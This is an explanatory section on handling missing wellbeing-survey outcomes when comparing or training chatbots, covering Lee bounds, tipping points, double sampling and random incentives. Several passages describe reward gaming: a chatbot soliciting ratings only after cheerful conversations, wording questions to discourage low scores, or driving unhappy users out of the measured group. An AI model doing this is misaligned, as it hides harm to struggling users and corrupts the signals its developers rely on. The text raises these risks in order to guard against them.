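Lee (2008; journal version 2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, gets a much narrower range by making an assumption about who answers rather than about how those who don't answer are doing. The paper evaluates Job Corps, an American training program for disadvantaged young people. Wages exist only for people with jobs, and the program could affect who had one. Four years after random assignment, about 61% of those offered the program had a recorded wage, compared with 57% of the control group. Worst-case bounds on the program's effect ran from more than halving wages to more than doubling them, while Lee's ran from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 10%.

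The assumption is monotonicity, which means that switching from one model to the other can change people's willingness to answer in only one direction. Because Model A has the higher response rate, everyone who would answer under B must also be someone who would answer under A. A's 580 respondents then consist of 480 people who would have answered under either model and 100 who answered only because they got A. Those 100 make up

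(0.58 − 0.48) / 0.58 = 17.2%

of A's answers. The developer can't identify them but can consider the two extremes. If they were the 100 happiest respondents, removing them leaves 380 scores of 70 and 100 scores of 30, an average of 61.7. If they were the 100 unhappiest, removing them leaves only scores of 70. B's respondents average 65.0, so A minus B is between −3.3 and +5.0.

This range applies only to people who would answer under either model. It happens to include the true difference of 4 points across all users, but the method doesn't guarantee that. The group excludes people who would answer under the other model but not under B, and people who would never answer. Of the 300 users who fare badly under B, only 60 answered, so the comparison leaves out the other 240. If a developer is worried that B drives unhappy people away, the comparison excludes the people it is worried about. Lee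 notes that, under these assumptions, researchers can't learn the effects on anyone else from the data, because at least one of each person's two possible outcomes is always missing.

The method works best when few people leave. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested chatbot conversations after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. In the first trial, 89.8% of people in the debunking conversations rated their belief afterward, compared with 97.7% of those who chatted about something unrelated. The debunking group's belief in their own conspiracy theory was 9.1 points lower on a 100-point scale. Trimming 8.1% of the control group's answers gave a range of 7.5 to 12.0 points for this effect. As long as monotonicity held, dropout alone could not explain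 any of the 12 effects that the researchers had reported as significant. When they also allowed for sampling error, two of the five effects from the first trial became uncertain.

Larger gaps in response rates quickly widen the bounds. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, had to trim 29.3% of the control group's results on one task. The estimated effect was +0.77, but the bounds ran from −1.58 to +1.90. The paper also advises extra caution because monotonicity was "less clear-cut" for that task.

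In the trial reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 625 ordinary ChatGPT users agreed to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The final survey reached 85.9% of the two-week group and 74.3% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6. The main analysis assumes that answers are missing at random. Lee's method would instead trim 13.6% of the two-week group's answers. For an outcome that follows a bell curve, this would move the estimate by about 0.25 standard deviations in either direction, nearly as much as the 0.3 effect the trial was designed to detect.

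Samii, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests*, use many recorded user traits to narrow the bounds. Semenova (2020), in *Generalized Lee Bounds*, uses such traits to let the direction of the effect on answering differ between kinds of people. If practical users answered more often under A and lonely users answered more often under B, the developer would trim A's answers in the first group and B's in the second. Semenova shows that the original assumption, that the direction is the same for everyone, fails even for Job Corps, the program Lee studied. But the direction must still be the same within each kind of user, and according to *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023), this may be too strong an assumption even among people with the same recorded traits.

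### Equal response rates and a false sense of precision

Lee's method trims nothing when both models have the same response rate. In the earlier example, a reminder brought in 100 more happy Model B users, which raised B's response rate to 58%, matching A's, and its respondent mean to 65.9. The upper and lower bounds are then equal, and both put A 2.8 points below B. The 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 4.3 points below, so the developer would confidently release B, the worse model.

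Monotonicity fails in this example because the reminder added people who would answer only under B, while bad experiences with B kept an equal number of people who would have answered under A from responding. If the same 580 people had answered under both models, the result would be right for them but still wrong for users as a whole.

A small violation of monotonicity is enough to undo the result. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 users would answer only under A and another 40 only under B. The developer would then have to trim 40 answers from each group. Removing A's unhappiest 40 and B's happiest 40 leaves both averages at 65.6, so the data could no longer rule out a tie. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) formalizes this check for medical trials in which some patients die. Researchers specify a range of plausible rates at which people violate monotonicity and see how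 the bounds change.

Lee calls monotonicity "fundamentally untestable" but suggests a limited check for cases where the two arms have equal response rates. The check compares respondents' baseline characteristics across the arms, so it misses differences that arise after sign-up.

The developer can avoid the assumption if the two response rates add up to more than 100%, because some people must then be willing to answer under either model. With rates of 58% and 48%, that group could be as small as 6% of users. It could consist entirely of people who score 30 under one model and 70 under the other, so the bounds run from −40 to +40. With 58% in both arms, the group is at least 16% of users and the bounds run from −25 to +15. If both rates are below 50%, this approach gives no information.

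Nearly equal response rates also occur in practice. About two months after the first conspiracy trial, Costello and colleagues surveyed 58.7% of the debunking group and 58.1% of the other participants about a second attempt on Trump's life. Lee's method would trim only about 1% of the debunking group's answers, even though more than 40% of the outcomes were missing. The researchers instead checked those results by weighting the people who responded, which works only if the recorded information explains who responded.

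### How different silent users would have to be

A pattern-mixture model gives respondents and silent users separate averages and combines them in proportion to their numbers. If silent users score δ points lower than respondents, the true mean is

m − (1 − P) × δ

Nobody knows δ, so the developer tries a range of values and looks for the tipping point, the value at which the conclusion changes. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, a guide for researchers who use patient questionnaires, recommends comparing the tipping point with the smallest difference in score that matters to patients. Analysts often subtract δ from a prediction based on each person's recorded information, but the logic is the same.

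With the same δ for both models, Model A's mean is 63.1 − 0.42δ and Model B's is 65.0 − 0.52δ, so the two are equal when δ is about 19 points. A developer might reasonably think silent users can't be doing that much worse than respondents, and conclude that B is safely ahead. The workflow's illustrative scale, which researchers should adapt to their own questionnaire, classes any tipping point above 10 points as stable.

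The developer would be wrong, even though neither model's silent users are 19 points below its respondents. The true gaps are 2.6 points for A and 13.5 for B. The test failed because it assumed that silence meant the same thing under both models. When δ can differ, A is ahead whenever B's gap exceeds the value in this table:

| Assumed gap for A's silent users | B's gap must exceed, original survey | B's gap must exceed, after the reminder |
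|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 2.6 (the true gap) | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| 19 | 19.0 | 25.6 |

The true gap for B is 13.5 in the original survey and 18.7 after the reminder, so A wins in both cases. When response rates are equal, a common δ lowers both averages by the same amount and cannot change the ranking, so the test would make B's false lead look completely secure.

Researchers use both versions. In *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology”*, a trial of an app for people with mild cognitive impairment, the researchers used the same δ for both groups. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes two trials, evoke and evoke+, that used a two-way analysis, varying the penalty δ separately in each group to look for combinations that would change the result. The value of δ can also vary within a group.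 *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* lets it depend on whether people had said they were HIV-positive, in a survey where many HIV test results were missing. A developer could similarly use a larger δ for people who stopped using the chatbot than for people who kept chatting but ignored the survey.

A tipping point is only useful if the developer has some idea which gaps are plausible. In the online therapy trials by Karin and colleagues, the 55 missing people who later answered scored an average of 2.2 points worse on depression than predicted by assuming they were like everyone else. That is about 8 points if the PHQ-9's range is rescaled to 100. This suggests that gaps of this size are realistic, but it can't show how much the gap would differ between two chatbots, and the ranking here depends on that difference.

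The same approach works for yes-or-no outcomes such as a serious decline in mental health. In an invented study by Rubinstein and colleagues, the observed difference is 13.5 percentage points. For dropout to explain away that difference, people who left for reasons related to the outcome would need to have at least 7.1 times the risk of similar people who stayed. This minimum assumes the most unfavorable case, in which everyone missing from the control group left for reasons related to the outcome and no one missing from the treatment group did. Rubinstein and colleagues use the same risk ratio in both groups because it is easier to explain, though they note that it can differ.

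### Using a lower bound as the reward

A cautious developer could train or select models on the lower end of the worst-case range instead of the respondent mean. This would pick the right model in the original example, where A's lower bound is 36.6 and B's is 31.2. It would also remove the incentive to discourage unhappy users from answering. The lower bound counts each missing answer as 0 on the 0 to 100 scale, so losing an answer can never raise it.

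The fixed floor provides that protection, but other pessimistic estimates may not. Suppose the developer assumes that silent users score 20 points lower than respondents and subtracts a penalty for them from the respondent mean. B's estimate is then 54.6. If the response rate of its badly-off users falls from 20% to 10%, the estimate rises to 56.3, because the respondent mean rises by more than the penalty does. The estimate would fall only if the assumed gap exceeded 78 points, which would put silent users' scores below zero.

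Lee's lower bound has the same weakness. In the original survey, the bounds on B minus A are −5.0 and +3.3. When 30 more of B's badly-off users stop answering, the bounds rise to −2.7 and +6.2. B looks better because those 30 people are no longer in the group that the bounds describe. Training on the lower bound would reward the model for pushing unhappy people out of the comparison.

The worst-case lower bound is flawed in a different way because it favors models whose users answer the survey. When the lowest possible score is zero, using this bound is the same as scoring every nonresponse as zero. The reminder that got responses from 100 happy B users raises B's bound to 38.2, above A's 36.6, without improving anyone's wellbeing.

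The lower bound can also penalize a model for helping its users. In the earlier case where people moved on because A had solved their problems, only 30% of its users who fared well answered. A's lower bound would then be 19.8, below B's 31.2, and a developer choosing by lower bound would reject the better model. Rubinstein and colleagues discuss a related measure that counts either the bad outcome or an outcome-related dropout, such as death, as a failure. They consider it appropriate when both events are undesirable, but a user who no longer needs the chatbot hasn't had a bad outcome.

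Raising the floor reduces these distortions but weakens the protection. If the developer assumes that silent users score 30, persuading a happy user who would score 70 to answer adds 40 points to the total instead of 70. But a user who would have scored 10 now adds 20 points by staying silent. The result is also a lower bound only if silent users average at least 30.

A developer could be stricter and replace a model only when the new one's lower bound exceeds the old one's upper bound. This rule would almost never select a worse model by mistake, but it would block nearly every improvement. For example, Model A's upper bound is 78.6, but if 48% of a new model's users answered and all gave the highest possible score, the new model's lower bound would be only 48.

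## Collecting the outcomes that would otherwise be missing

The surest way to narrow such wide ranges is to collect some of the missing scores. A developer can survey users more often, so that those who drop out have already given a recent answer, or contact those who didn't respond again. Contacting them again works best when the developer chooses them at random, because the users who are easiest to reach may again be the ones who fared well.

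### Shorter surveys, sent more often

England's therapy services had a final score for nearly every patient because they collected scores at every session. A chatbot developer could ask one or two questions a week. If these check-ins provided a recent score for 390 of Model B's 520 silent users, and those scores were still accurate on day 28, only 130 outcomes would be unknown. The worst-case range for B's average would shrink from 52 points to 13. Even so, using an old score to help predict the missing one is safer than copying the old score in its place.

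Who asks the questions also matters. Clark and colleagues explain that in Doncaster, the staff who treated patients usually read the questionnaires to them over the phone at the start of a session and typed in the answers. In 2023, Clark and others urged researchers who run therapy trials to fill gaps in their data with session scores like these. Strauss, Barkham and Bibby-Jones (2023) replied in *Overcoming the scourge of missing data in psychotherapy trials* that such scores are open to bias. Practitioners know which treatment a patient is getting, usually collect the scores themselves and routinely discuss them with the patient as part of treatment. The timing of the last session also varies.

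Strauss and colleagues tested the suggestion on data from their own trial of two kinds of guided self-help for depression. Filling the gaps with the latest session scores left only 3.4% of outcomes missing. The better treatment's advantage was 1.4 points on the PHQ-9, compared with 1.5 in their original analysis, which suggests that missing data hadn't distorted the comparison. The similar result is weaker evidence that session scores are accurate, because practitioners collected them in both arms, and a similar bias in each would cancel out.

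The same concern is more serious when a chatbot asks for its own rating, because training would reinforce whatever way of asking brought in high scores. The model might learn to ask for ratings after cheerful conversations but not after bad ones, or to word the question so that a low answer feels rude. Nobody appears to have tested this with wellbeing surveys, but Meta's chatbot learned its habit of saying goodbye through a similar process.

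Some evidence suggests that smaller, more frequent surveys keep people answering. In *Smartphone App–Based Survey Deployment Patterns and Longitudinal Response Rate*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 492 members of the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study in Massachusetts, to receive either a full set of health surveys every four weeks or half a set every two weeks. Both groups returned about 75% of their surveys in the first eight weeks. By the last period, which began in week 24, the two-week group was returning 58% and the four-week group 50%. In the two-week group, 28% of people returned nothing, compared with 38% in the four-week group.

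The participants were unpaid, so the trial is more relevant to a chatbot than studies of paid panels are. But they were 74 on average and belonged to families that had taken part in research for decades. The two-week group also got more notifications, so the extra contact may have helped as much as the smaller batches. The main results don't show whether the additional answers came from people who were doing badly.

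The length of a survey also affects how many people respond. Across 56 trials of mailed questionnaires, the odds of a response were about 1.6 times as high for shorter forms as for longer ones. A developer who wants to ask about many things can split the questions among users. *Impact of Length or Relevance of Questionnaires on Attrition in Online Trials* describes a trial of an online alcohol program in which researchers gave each participant one of four secondary questionnaires, chosen at random, instead of all four. This made the results of each questionnaire less precise, but because the assignment was random, the answers this design left out are missing completely at random. A developer could ask everyone the same question about wellbeing and randomly divide the other questions among users.

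### Pursuing a random sample of silent users

In double sampling, researchers choose a random subset of the people who didn't answer and put much more effort into reaching them. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed this for surveys in 1946, with a cheap mailing to everyone and then face-to-face interviews with a random sample of those who hadn't replied. If a share P of users answer the original survey, with an average of m, and the pursued sample has an average of m₂, the estimate for all users is

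P × m + (1 − P) × m₂

Suppose the developer phones a random 100 of the 520 Model B users who didn't respond, and all of them answer. Their expected average is 51.5, so the estimate is 0.48 × 65.0 + 0.52 × 51.5 = 58.0, the true mean. The 95% interval, about 56 to 60, is wider than the interval around the respondent mean but is centered on the right value. If the developer does the same for Model A, its expected lead is 4 points, with an interval from about 1.3 to 6.7. These 200 answers would probably be enough to identify the better model, which additional ordinary survey responses could not do, however many the developer collected.

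Some people will still refuse, and they may be the ones faring worst. Suppose only 72 of the 100 answer, 46 faring well and 26 faring badly, with an average score of 55.6. If the developer assumes the other 28 are similar to those 72, the estimate is 60.1, which is 2.1 points too high instead of 7. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) avoids that assumption by applying worst-case bounds only to the people who refuse twice. Scoring those 28 people at 0 and then at 100 puts Model B's mean between 52.0 and 66.6, compared with 31.2 to 83.2 before the phone calls.

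If S is the share of pursued people who answer, the width of the range is (1 − P) × (1 − S) times the length of the scale. This range is much narrower than before but still too wide to rank the two models. Even if refusing were unrelated to wellbeing, more than 92% of the pursued users in each group would have to answer for the bounds to show that A was better.

Coppock and colleagues tried double sampling in an online experiment on how news articles affect people's views of political division. Of 1,980 participants, 536 didn't complete a second survey ten days later, which paid $1. The researchers offered $4 to 100 of them, chosen at random, and 72 answered. Adding these answers narrowed the worst-case range for the articles' effect from [−1.54, 1.71] to [−0.34, 0.57] on a scale from 0 to 6. The narrower range still includes zero, so the articles may have had no effect or an effect in either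 direction.

The method requires outcome stability, Coppock and colleagues' term for people giving the same answer when pursued as they would have given at first. A higher payment or a human voice on the phone could change their answers. Delay is a particular problem for wellbeing, because a person's score on day 50 may differ from the one they would have given on day 28. A developer could vary the method of contact to separate the effect of the phone from the effect of who responds. In *Following Up Nonrespondents to an Online Weight Management Intervention*, Couper, Peytchev and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 700 nonrespondents to follow-up by mail or phone, after the online program had lost 85% of its participants by the 12-month survey.

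Studies of HIV treatment show how much missing people's outcomes can matter. In *Overestimates of Survival after HAART*, researchers followed 410 patients on antiretroviral drugs, recorded 29 deaths and lost track of 68 people. They then tried to trace all 68 and learned that 40 had died, which raised the known death rate from 7.1% to 16.8%. They never found 22 of the others, whose immune systems had been much weaker before treatment than those of patients still in care, so the true death rate was probably higher still.

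The researchers in that study tried to trace everyone. When there are too many people to trace, researchers have to choose a random sample. *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up* describes a Ugandan clinic where staff traced patients under an administrative directive and were more likely to trace those lost recently than those lost earlier. This broke a central assumption of the correction. A developer who phones the users who left most recently, or those who seem friendliest in the logs, would make the same mistake.

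How many people the developer can reach depends heavily on who they are. *Would loss to follow-up bias the outcome evaluation of patients* describes a Norwegian registry of back surgery that interviewed 138 of 142 nonrespondents (97%) by phone, after finding them through hospital records, phone directories and the national population register. In *Response rate of patient reported outcomes*, researchers phoned 248 hospital patients who had ignored a questionnaire and a reminder. Half answered, and 59 (24%) took part. Another 45 promised to take part but didn't. At that 24% rate, the range for Model B would narrow only modestly, from 52 points to almost 40. Someone who tried a chatbot for a week has less reason to take a call than a surgical patient does, so a developer should probably plan for a rate closer to 24% than to 97%.

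### Paying and reminding people at random

Payments and reminders often raise response rates, though not always. *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, a review, pooled 24 trials in postal surveys and found that contacting nonrespondents again multiplied the odds of a response by 1.33. A Norwegian survey, *Incentives and participation in a medical survey*, found no clear benefit from lottery tickets or a prize draw, but phone reminders brought in another 15% of the people invited. Neither result shows whether the additional respondents differ from the rest.

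Varying the payment at random can show this. Two randomly chosen groups have the same average wellbeing, apart from chance, so if the group offered more money gives a different average score, nonresponse must be biasing at least one of the two averages. The developer can also estimate the average among reluctant users, the ones who answer only when the payment is high. If a share P₀ answers without payment, with an average of m₀, and a share P₁ answers with payment, with an average of m₁, the reluctant users' average is

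(P₁ × m₁ − P₀ × m₀) / (P₁ − P₀)

If 48% of Model B's users answer without payment and average 65, while 60% answer when offered $20 and average 61, then the 12% who answer only when paid average 45. This calculation assumes that the payment doesn't discourage anyone from answering or change anyone's answer.

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) used this design in a survey about work during Norway's first COVID-19 lockdown. Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of adults and randomly varied their chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. The agency could also link everyone it invited, including nonrespondents, to official records of earnings and employment, so the researchers could measure the survey's error.

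| | No prize | 7% or 10% chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|
| Share who completed the survey | 45.7% | 51.6% |
| Overestimate of average monthly earnings before lockdown (true value $3,096) | $570 | $930 |
| Respondents who said they had applied for unemployment benefits | 7.5% | 10.4% |

The prize brought in more answers but made the estimate of earnings less accurate. People who took part only because of the prize had earned more than the others before the lockdown. The lockdown left about 32% of them furloughed or out of work, compared with 3% of those who took part without a prize. The 32% is imprecise because it rests on a difference of six percentage points in participation. Weighting by age, gender, education and immigration status didn't solve the problem, and in the group with the better chance of a prize it increased the error in the share of people who had lost their jobs from 2.1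 to 4.6 percentage points.

Reminders had the opposite effect. People who answered only after a late reminder had earned less and were less likely to have had a job than those who answered earlier. Dutz and colleagues suggest that some nonrespondents see the invitation and decide it isn't worth their time, while others never notice it. Payment can change the minds of the first group, and a reminder might reach the second.

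This is a serious problem for methods that extrapolate from reluctant respondents to people who never answer. Dutz and colleagues used the random prizes in a Heckman model and estimated that 83% of adults had jobs before the lockdown, when the true figure was 57%. Their own model, which uses both prizes and reminders and treats the two kinds of nonrespondent separately, came closer.

The same error could occur with Model B. Its average falls from 65 among willing users to 45 among reluctant ones, and a straight line through those values would put the average for all users at about 48. But the true mean is 58, so the 40% who don't answer even for $20 must average 53.5. They are doing better than the reluctant users, perhaps because many of them never saw the survey.

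Random payments are therefore more reliable for detecting selection than for correcting it. Even as a test they can miss selection, because two groups with equal averages may both be missing the same kind of unhappy people. The Norwegian results concern jobs, so they don't predict which way payments or reminders would shift a wellbeing score. But the test is cheap because researchers can randomly distribute money they would have spent on incentives anyway, as the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago notes in a summary of the study.

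### Reaching people who have left

Users who have stopped using the chatbot are the hardest to measure, and they have the best claim to be left alone. The developer has three main ways to learn about them:

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question when someone cancels or deletes an account | The reason for leaving, and how the person feels that day | People who just stop opening the app, and anything that happens later | A few seconds, if answering is optional and doesn't delay the cancellation |
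| Email, text message or phone call | Wellbeing weeks after leaving | People who have changed their contact details or refuse | An interruption from a company the person chose to leave |
| Linked health records | Hospital admissions, prescriptions and deaths, even among people who never answer | Distress that nobody treated, and people who don't consent | No time, but a large loss of privacy |

An exit question could distinguish users who solved their problem from those who felt let down, which can't be determined from the logs. Researchers on the back surgery registry asked nonrespondents for their main reason and sorted the answers into five groups, including forgetting, being tired of questionnaires and being ill. Only some of those reasons are likely to be related to health. For a chatbot, an exit question is best used to learn why people leave, because a score given on the day someone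 deletes the app can't replace one given three weeks later.

Developers have to arrange a way to contact users outside the product at the start, while users are still there to agree to it. The Kenyan HIV program in *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* routinely recorded where to find every patient, so it could look for a sample of those who later disappeared. The wording of the survey invitation may matter too. According to *Effects of an Increased Financial Incentive on Follow-up*, people in smoking trials who haven't managed to quit may believe that their data are no longer useful. Someone who gave up on a chatbot could easily think the same, so developers should say plainly in the invitation that they want to hear from people who stopped using it or didn't like it.

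Contacting people to measure an outcome can also change that outcome. *The effect of tracer contact on return to care* describes a Zambian study in which the people who traced patients who had dropped out of HIV care also encouraged them to return and sometimes went with them to the clinic. They were right to help, but a patient's later health therefore partly reflects the visit. A researcher who phones a former chatbot user and finds them in crisis should help them too. The developer should then record the score from the start of the call and not treat later scores as evidence about the chatbot alone.

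The Zambian team checked patients' files for a recent visit or death before trying to contact anyone, which spared some people a call. A chatbot developer has no such files and would need each user's consent to link health records. Users who consent may differ from those who don't, so linkage adds another selection problem. The records are also ambiguous. If a chatbot persuades a depressed user to see a doctor, the new prescription might look like a sign of harm, even though it could be the conversation's best result. Deaths and emergency admissions are easier to interpret, but they are so rare that they are more useful for checking safety than for training.

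The developer should still count people who ask for no further contact as missing. *Long term follow-up of a randomised controlled trial of services* excluded 107 people who had made this request, along with 332 who had died and 190 who had moved away. Of the people who could still be contacted, 87% replied, and they made up 73% of the 3,746 who had joined the original trial. A developer that reported only the 87% would leave out the users who most wanted to end contact.

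### Safeguards during training

Researchers have tested double sampling, random payments and survey schedules in ordinary surveys and trials. The safeguards below are proposals for chatbot training, and nobody appears to have published a test of them with wellbeing rewards.

A basic precaution is to run the survey separately from the model. The developer would set the survey date when it assigns a user to a model, and a separate system would send the same invitation and reminders to everyone, including people who had deleted the app. The chatbot wouldn't introduce the survey or have access to its date or the answers. Strauss and colleagues point out that medical trial standards similarly call for assessors who don't know which treatment a patient received. This would prevent the chatbot from choosing when to ask or how to word the question, but users who disliked the chatbot could still ignore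 the company's email.

The developer should also report response rates for each model, broken down by how users were doing at sign-up. *FACTORS ASSOCIATED WITH LONGITUDINAL DIGITAL SURVEY ENGAGEMENT* found that people with fewer depressive symptoms returned more of their questionnaires in the Framingham surveys. An overall rate can hide a change in one group. If the response rate of Model B's badly-off users fell from 20% to 10%, its overall rate would only fall from 48% to 45%. The developer would need about 4,300 users per version for an 80% chance of detecting the overall drop. About 200 badly-off users per version would be enough if the developer could identify them, but sign-up scores do so only imperfectly.

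Earlier trials give a rough idea of how much dropout is normal. *Differential attrition and engagement in randomized controlled trials* pooled workplace mental health trials and found that attrition averaged about 22% in the treatment groups and 21% in the control groups. *Recruitment, adherence and attrition challenges in internet-based indicated prevention programs* describes an online program to prevent eating disorders in which 24% of participants in the treatment groups and 44% in the control group completed the final questionnaire. A developer who sees a gap like that should not use the scores to choose a model until they know more about the missing users.

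This suggests pausing training if the two versions' response rates diverge by more than a set amount in any risk group, or if the average score rises while the response rate falls, as happened in the math-training experiment. The developer should set the limits in advance and allow for chance, because checking ten independent groups every week at the usual 5% significance level would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of weeks. After a pause, the developer would follow up with a random sample of nonrespondents from both versions and resume only if the new model still looked at least as good as the old one.

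Monitoring can't catch every problem. Model B would have passed any check on overall response rates after the reminder to its happy users. Before every major release, a developer should therefore follow up with some of the users who didn't respond, even if monitoring hasn't found a problem.

The developer could also use the pursued answers in training. If it pursues 100 of 520 silent users at random, each of their answers should count 5.2 times. Unlike the weights in ordinary inverse probability weighting, this one is known exactly, because the developer set the odds. If everyone who is pursued answers, a conversation earns no extra reward on average when it leads an unhappy user to ignore the survey, since that user has a 100 in 520 chance of counting 5.2 times. Training becomes noisier, though, because the 580 combined answers carry about as much information as 314 equally weighted ones.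 The method also misses people who never answer, so if a conversation leaves someone so unhappy that they ignore the survey and then refuse the call, their score still never reaches the model.
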